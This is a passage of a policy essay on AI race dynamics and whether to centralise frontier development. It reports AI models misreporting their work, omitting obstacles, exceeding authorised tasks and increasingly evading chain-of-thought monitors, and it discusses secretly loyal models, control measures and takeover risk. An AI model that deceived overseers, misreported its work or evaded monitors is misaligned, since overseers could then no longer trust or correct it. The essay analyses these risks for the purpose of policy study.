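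A new automated check later revealed that, despite the policy, OpenAI had accidentally graded written reasoning in some training runs for models it had already released. OpenAI's analysis suggested that this had done little damage. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar mistakes at Anthropic. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning.) It adds that Anthropic relied little on the reasoning for its safety claims, so protecting it wasn't a top priority. The post also congratulates OpenAI on apparently avoiding the mistake. Outsiders couldn't tell that OpenAI had made it too, and OpenAI itself didn't know until the new check found it.

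A lab may believe a finding about a technical risk, write a good rule in response and still break it without noticing. Neither a larger lead nor a more powerful chief executive would prevent this. An automatic check on every training run might, and a lab could run one even while racing.

Avoiding the harmful practice of grading models' reasoning also didn't guarantee that the reasoning would stay readable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that the model was concealing messages in ordinary text, and the model broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the next version was even better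 at evading monitors in some tests, and thinks OpenAI has no plan to reverse the trend. These changes could happen without grading the reasoning, because a more capable model may have more control over what it writes.

The remedy could therefore put a lab at a much greater disadvantage. A lab gives up little by leaving the reasoning ungraded. But if readable reasoning eventually requires a less capable model, a lab that insists on it will fall behind one that doesn't. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, has called for labs to agree on shared limits "in order to avoid races to the bottom", according to The Stack. OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-6 Astra with the decline it had reported.

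### GPT-6.1 Astra, a late finding

OpenAI discovered the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra much later in development. It had planned to release the model in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing had shown the model to be more deceptive than its predecessor. The model sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse on two safety evaluations, and that OpenAI cancelled the launch one day before its annual developer conference.

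Someone had looked for problems, and OpenAI's leaders believed the results and had the authority to cancel the release. Cancelling was also easier because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. But that gave OpenAI a substitute for only one product, not for its way of training models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Seven weeks is probably too short to have replaced a basic training method, though OpenAI could have changed important parts of the training in that time.

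The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, according to the OpenAI document that Mowshowitz quotes. Honest reporting was one of the areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. We can't tell whether the two faults have the same cause, but if they do, OpenAI has done more to reduce the faults than to fix the method that produces them.

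Greenblatt had a similar worry about GPT-6 Astra, which showed much less of several specific kinds of misconduct than the previous model, to the point that they had almost disappeared. Transformer quotes him as saying that this looked like "papering over specific problems rather than solving the underlying misaligned drives". A lab that plans to launch in a few weeks has a strong incentive to fix whatever problems its tests measure. If researchers discover a problem early, they have more time to look for its cause, and fewer of their colleagues have a launch to protect.

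The fault also came with a benefit. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the danger that the model would take unauthorised actions. Customers want an agent that works around obstacles, but sometimes the obstacle is a rule the agent should follow. If both kinds of behaviour come from the same training, a lab can't remove the danger without making its product less valuable.

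### Discoveries that attract rivals

A warning about a method can also encourage others to pursue it. In April 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published evidence that nuclear fission might sustain a chain reaction, although Leo Szilárd had asked physicists to keep such results private. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about a possible new explosive. Withholding results could also alert other countries to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the research had become secret, and urged Stalin to build a bomb.

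Whether the discovery of a risk attracts rivals depends on why the method is dangerous. No rival would want the control rods at Ignalina, because their fault had no use. A nuclear chain reaction was dangerous and valuable for the same reason, so anyone who learned of the danger also learned of the opportunity. A persistent AI agent falls somewhere in between. A careful lab may drop the training that produced it, while a competitor may decide that it can keep the persistence and control the risks.

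Suppose two labs already use a dangerous method and ten others have never considered it. If a public warning persuades both to stop but leads three of the ten to try the method, the number of labs using it rises from two to three. A lab might reduce this problem by describing the danger without the details that make the method work. That is easiest for findings like the one about written reasoning, where the advice is to avoid a practice that offers little reward. It's much harder when other researchers need the full method to check whether the danger is real.

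A single project with no known rival to warn could keep a dangerous discovery secret. If the secret held, nobody else would adopt the method, but nobody outside could check the finding or insist that the project act on it. The Soviet reactor designers were in that position between 1983 and 1986, when their own organisation needed the warning.

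## How such control could come about, and what it costs

Premise 5 is that someone can create a single, fully controlled project. The four main routes are a patient private lab, a national project, an international agreement, and a common rule for separate labs. The first two would put one actor in charge, while the other two would leave several labs in business and would be meant to give them the same freedom to be careful.

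### A patient private lab

In the early 2010s, DeepMind was roughly in the position that the argument describes. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the lab in London in 2010, when few serious researchers would admit to working on AGI. Google bought it in 2014, which solved its funding problem. Hassabis expected to have time to spare before AGI arrived. He said on DeepMind's podcast in 2022 that he had always imagined the lab would stop pushing performance as its systems approached the dangerous stage, and would recruit the world's best mathematicians and scientists to analyse those systems in detail. In 2025 he told The Guardian that he would have preferred to keep AI in the lab for longer.

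This plan required others to trust DeepMind enough to stay out, and some didn't. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, to say that nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk by email that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he had feared Hassabis might create one. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made these emails public.

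The prospect of a single project therefore helped create its first serious rival. OpenAI then gained a rival in a similar way when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. After ChatGPT's success, Google merged its two main AI labs under Hassabis in 2023 and hurried to catch up.

Even without OpenAI, DeepMind might have faced competitors. Facebook and Baidu were already building AI labs, and in 2017 Google's other lab published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. DeepMind also lacked full control over its own work. Its founders spent years negotiating with Google for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

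Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, is the clearest current attempt at a patient lab. In its founding statement, SSI promised that its business model would insulate safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure. In *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, Singh quotes the company as saying it has "one goal and one product". SSI raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a reported valuation of $32 billion. Nvidia then invested another $5 billion.

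SSI may be insulated from customers, but it still has rivals. Meta tried to buy it in 2025, then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. That November, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might release something before reaching superintelligence, because superintelligence might take a long time and he saw value in letting the world experience powerful AI. By July 2026 the company had access to Nvidia's newest chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that it might be about to show a product. A release would give SSI customers and give its investors a way to compare it with other labs. It wouldn't prove that SSI had given in to commercial pressure, since Sutskever's stated reasons for a release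 had nothing to do with revenue.

For this route to work, a lab needs a method nobody else has, funders who will wait, staff who will stay, and secrecy. Patient funding exists in December 2026, but it is spread across many labs. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new research labs that raised a combined $23 billion in two years. Fewer than 35 per cent of them had released a commercial product. The race would probably return as soon as one of these labs showed that its method worked. If SSI's method leaked, Anthropic could spend about ten times as much on copying it as SSI has ever raised. SSI's total reported funding is about $8 billion, while Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale alone.

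### A national project

A government could merge the labs by law instead of waiting for one to win. The United States did something like this with nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of fissile material and the plants that made it, and private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954.

Without a new law, the president's powers are much less certain. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national defence contracts ahead of other orders, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. The government could probably use it to give a national project first access to chips. It is much less clear whether the act could force a lab to build a model it doesn't want to build, remove a model's safeguards, or hand over its staff and research. In 2023 President Biden used the act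 to require companies to report their largest training runs, and critics said even this stretched a power meant for surveys of industrial capacity. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which would not let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead penalised the company by labelling it a supply-chain risk.

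An outright takeover would be even harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Congress could authorise a takeover of the labs, but the Constitution would require the government to pay for them. Anthropic alone would cost more than the $81 billion it raised, since it sold only some of its shares. Much of Google DeepMind's staff is in London, so a project that included all its staff would need British consent.

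Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, is the most careful comparison of one project with several and covers four effects.

*Domestic racing* would fall, since there would be no competing Western projects. It might fall less than it first appears, because teams inside the project could still compete with each other, and regulation might have reduced racing between separate labs anyway. Competition also improves safety in some ways, because labs examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

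The effect on *racing with China* is unclear. Combining all the West's compute could lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to slow down later. But China might centralise too. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a merger makes it 25 per cent faster for two years. If China's pace doesn't change, the lead grows to 12 months. If China also becomes 25 per cent faster, the lead shrinks to 4.8 months, because China covers the same gap in capability more quickly. Both countries would also reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Bureaucracy might slow the American project, and China might try to slow it further, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If the government had justified the project to the public as a way to beat China, pausing would also be politically harder, even with a longer lead.

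*Security* could improve or worsen. A single project could spend more on protection and would have fewer separate systems to defend, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. If thieves have a 30 per cent chance of success against each of three labs, and the attempts are independent, they have a 66 per cent chance of stealing at least one model. Merging the labs would then reduce the chance of theft unless thieves had more than a 66 per cent chance of success against the new project. Forethought expects a merger to do more to keep models away from terrorists than from China, which has more resources and would have a stronger motive to attack.

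*Power* would become more concentrated. They are surest of this effect, although its size depends on how well the government designs the project. It is also the main reason for their tentative best guess that centralisation would do more harm than good, and they warn against being very confident that it would be good.

Forethought disagrees with people who think this debate is pointless because centralisation is inevitable. One reason those people give is that training will become too expensive for more than one project. Forethought replies that rising costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If training the best model costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two labs that each trained one and split the market equally would both make a profit. A government can also get involved through contracts and partnerships without merging the labs.

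The present US administration prefers what Trump called "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Its new Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal policy but doesn't run a lab. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) A disaster could quickly create political support for a single controlled project, but the infrastructure wouldn't be built any faster. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that a secure project would need new data centres with security built in from the start, and that essential infrastructure takes years to deliver.

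The same document also describes how the race would return. It recommends integrating the project from the start with an offensive counterintelligence campaign to disrupt adversaries' similar projects. Those adversaries would presumably try to disrupt the American project in return, and would have one more reason to hurry. A single project at home could therefore leave its controller facing a more hostile rival than any of the merged companies had faced. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, greater hostility leads the front-runner to take fewer precautions.

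### An international agreement

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow down together. They delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Greenblatt's Plan A is a separate document, although both involve strong international cooperation and about a decade of extra time.

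Despite the shared control, Plan A would not create a single project. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it as four principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The countries would ban a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. They would also make frontier research public, let several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, and make progress reversible so that neither side gains by leaving the deal. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could verify what the others were doing.

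The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the verification in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It has three steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each chip to a licensed customer.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the rest. The plan's estimate is that this would locate 98.5 per cent of them.
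3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors install equipment that shows what the other side is doing. This equipment would take another one to two years to develop.

With verification in place, the two countries set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They don't assume that these systems are aligned. Guards search people who enter and leave the data centres, the network connections are too slow to steal a model through, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. The contained systems then do a huge amount of alignment research, and the countries don't build superintelligence until that research succeeds.

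Alexander also gives several reasons not to take as long as fifty years. Treaties collapse, and the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous model might eventually need only the hardware of a university department. Someone may also have hidden the missing 1.5 per cent of chips.

The hidden chips would matter more as algorithms improved, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a dangerous training run would take two months on all the world's chips. On 1.5 per cent of them it would take about 11 years, but only 13 months if somebody discovered an algorithm ten times as efficient. The plan therefore depends on slowing algorithmic progress as well as counting chips. But the plan also makes research public, so a hidden project could read about every improvement.

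One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted criminal penalties for spreading new methods, and doubted that limits on giant data centres alone could prevent extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, was open to such penalties if there was enough political will, but worried that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the labs' safety arguments. Another commenter pointed out that if Chinese and American officials sat in each other's labs and learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could secretly run it. The bargain would then hold only if both governments feared misalignment enough to refrain.

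A third objection is that if the agreement fails, the extra data centres Plan A builds to speed up alignment research would make a renewed race faster. To address this, the scenario puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips to stop the other from capturing them. That reduces the incentive to leave the agreement, but the destruction has to work when trust has vanished. *Additional research for plan a* also reports the team's "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

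The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants a stricter agreement. Its researchers published a draft in November 2025, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence while it remained unsafe. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about 20 times that many. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft would also ban research that makes dangerous AI cheaper to train, and inspectors would check on researchers as well as chips.

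MIRI's proposed halt deals with better algorithms more directly than Plan A does, but it would require governments to police research, and inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect an idea. People would also wait longer for any benefits of more capable AI. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will doesn't yet exist. The choice between the two plans depends on how long a treaty can last and whether more capable AI would help solve alignment. If a halt would collapse after ten years, researchers might use the time better under Plan A. Someone who expects the contained systems to deceive their supervisors has more reason to prefer the halt. Kokotajlo has called a long halt a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

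Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's verification hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, so money is not the main obstacle. Plan A puts the probability of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if the plan is carried out. Axios' *First look* lists a gridlocked Congress, global competition and tensions with China among the obstacles. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that would probably not listen.

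### A common rule for separate labs

A common rule needs much less political change than a merger and could bring most of the safety benefit. In Gan's model, three labs under a common rule go as slowly as a lone lab would. Such a rule has to cover every lab close enough to matter, limit something that determines the pace, let others check compliance, and leave any lab that cheats worse off than if it had complied.

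By early December 2026, governments and labs had produced several agreements and proposals, but none yet met all four conditions:

| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on pace | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six US companies, voluntarily | None directly | Signed on 29 September |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | None | Agreed in September |
| Amodei's waiting period | Every frontier lab, if it became law | 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model to build others | Proposal |
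| OpenAI's capability thresholds | Labs that adopt the standard | A stop at each threshold until safeguards are ready | Proposal |

The White House Accord is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts describe its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor to check both, and an independent committee of the board to make sure the company fixes any faults. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

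CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by then. If the auditors do their job, labs may learn more about their own faults, but a lab could pass every audit and still train its next model as fast as it liked.

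OpenAI's proposal comes closer to a limit on pace. It would set evolving limits on how far AI exceeds people, and labs could go beyond each capability threshold only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor the model. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, so a strict version of this test could stop OpenAI's own models. OpenAI has not said how monitorable a model would have to be to pass.

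An agreement among labs to slow down by delaying products may break competition law. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has opened an investigation into several AI companies and has warned them against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors. One possible solution is a voluntary agreement approved under the Defense Production Act, which companies that join can use as a defence in an antitrust case. A law that imposed the same limit on everyone would be simpler.

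A purely American rule would still leave out Chinese labs, which are about six or seven months behind. If American labs slowed to three quarters of China's pace, their lead would last 24 to 28 months. This might give researchers the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment, although part of that time would be spent on ordinary development. A longer slowdown would need China's participation.

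The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. In September they agreed to exchange views on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and he and Trump agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

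None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips three days before the summit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China was threatening countermeasures and that the summit produced no major breakthrough. After the summit, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An incident channel could still keep a false alarm from becoming a crisis, and officials who get used to sharing test methods may find it easier to negotiate a limit later.

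Even a binding rule could fail gradually, because labs would put their effort into whatever the rule didn't measure. If it capped the compute for pretraining, labs could do more reinforcement learning. If it required a wait only after large improvements, they could make many small ones. Regulators would have to keep updating the rule, and labs know more about the next loophole than regulators do. Merging the labs would end this contest only if the merged project had no regulator to evade.

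### What one controller would cost

A single project could help a few people seize power. Today, if a lab's leaders abused their models, competitors would have similar models and the expertise to expose the abuse. Forethought argues that a single project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. If the project worked closely with the US government, it and the president would be less independent of each other. Someone inside could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve everybody, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect it.

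Having several labs doesn't remove this danger. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Kokotajlo warns that even labs that succeed in controlling superintelligence would create one obedient to "a tiny handful of people". One lab could also pull so far ahead that the others no longer restrained it. As safeguards, Forethought suggests outside oversight, cheap access to the leader's models, or a rule that the leader must sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the last rule would keep rivals within about a year of the leader.

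A central project could also have checks and balances, such as limits on lobbying and a duty to publish its risk assessments. But these would constrain a monopoly only as long as somebody enforced them, whereas competing labs have to attract customers to survive. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project from ignoring its constraints once it had huge amounts of power. A board with the right to halt training could do so only if the project still obeyed it.

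One project is also a single point of failure. If every product used the same base model, they would all share any hidden fault in it. Separate labs may share faults too, since they train on similar data with similar methods, but they have at least some chance of catching each other's faults. Plan A uses this by having AI systems from different companies and countries monitor each other.

A merger would also mean that fewer approaches are tried. Singh mentions Conjecture, a company that has explored a design meant to limit what AI systems can do and make them reason in ways people can follow. A central project might fund such work, but its managers would have to choose it over their own method. Without a monopoly, a researcher turned down by one organisation can look for another.

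How much these drawbacks matter depends on how likely one thinks an AI takeover would be without centralisation. Suppose centralisation would remove a quarter of the takeover risk but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk were 10 per cent, centralisation would do more harm than good, because it would prevent only 2.5 points of that risk, but at 60 per cent it would prevent 15 points and be worthwhile. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misalignment below 10 per cent, which helps explain why they lean against centralisation. Someone who believes Gan's main calibration, which gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, could accept the rest of Hadshar and Davidson's analysis and reach the opposite conclusion.

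### One success or one failure

The main reply to these objections is that each additional project adds another chance of an irreversible disaster. If five labs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is 23 per cent. This holds even if none of them hurries, so it is a reason for fewer projects that does not depend on race pressure.

More labs also mean more chances to find a solution. Suppose each lab has a 40 per cent chance of discovering how to align its systems:

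| What decides the outcome | One lab | Five labs |
|---|---|---|
| One lab's success saves everyone | 40% | 92% |
| One lab's failure destroys everyone | 40% | 1% |

The first row applies if the successful lab shares its method and the others adopt it in time, or if its AI can defend against the others' systems. The second applies if a badly aligned AI can do irreversible harm before anyone can stop it. People who favour centralisation often think attack is easier than defence, as with engineered pandemics, where one release could kill millions before a vaccine existed. Their opponents reply that one responsible lab could also change how the others behave, for instance by showing experimentally that standard training produces deceptive models.

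At present, the first row is probably closer to the truth. The escapes and attacks of 2026 destroyed nothing irreplaceable, and several labs could learn from them. The second row will matter more if models become able to cause irreversible disasters. This gives some reason to keep many labs now and restrict the most dangerous work later. But governments would then have to recognise the right moment and take the work away from labs that had grown richer and more powerful by then.

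The numbers also hold only if the labs' results are independent. If all five use the same training method and it has a fatal flaw, they will fail together, and five labs will be little better or worse than one. A rule requiring every lab to meet the same standard before making an attempt could reduce the number of dangerous attempts without closing any labs.

### Limiting a central project to pretraining

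Forethought suggests a compromise that would centralise only part of the work. One project would do all the frontier pretraining and safety testing. It would then share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Nobody in the West could race to pretrain a larger model. Because the project would not sell products itself, it would also have less opportunity to charge monopoly prices or build political influence with its profits.

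Reinforcement learning makes it harder to centralize pretraining alone, because much of a model's ability now comes from training after pretraining. If private companies did that later training, they could race to build the most capable agent from the same base model. If the central project did it instead, it would control much more of what makes AI powerful. Even a project limited to pretraining would need to do some further training to test its models properly, and its staff would want capable AI research assistants. They would then have private access to better AI than anyone else.

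The government could inspect the project to check that it used those assistants only for research. But the inspectors would need to understand systems that no other organisation had built, and most people qualified to do so would probably work for the project.
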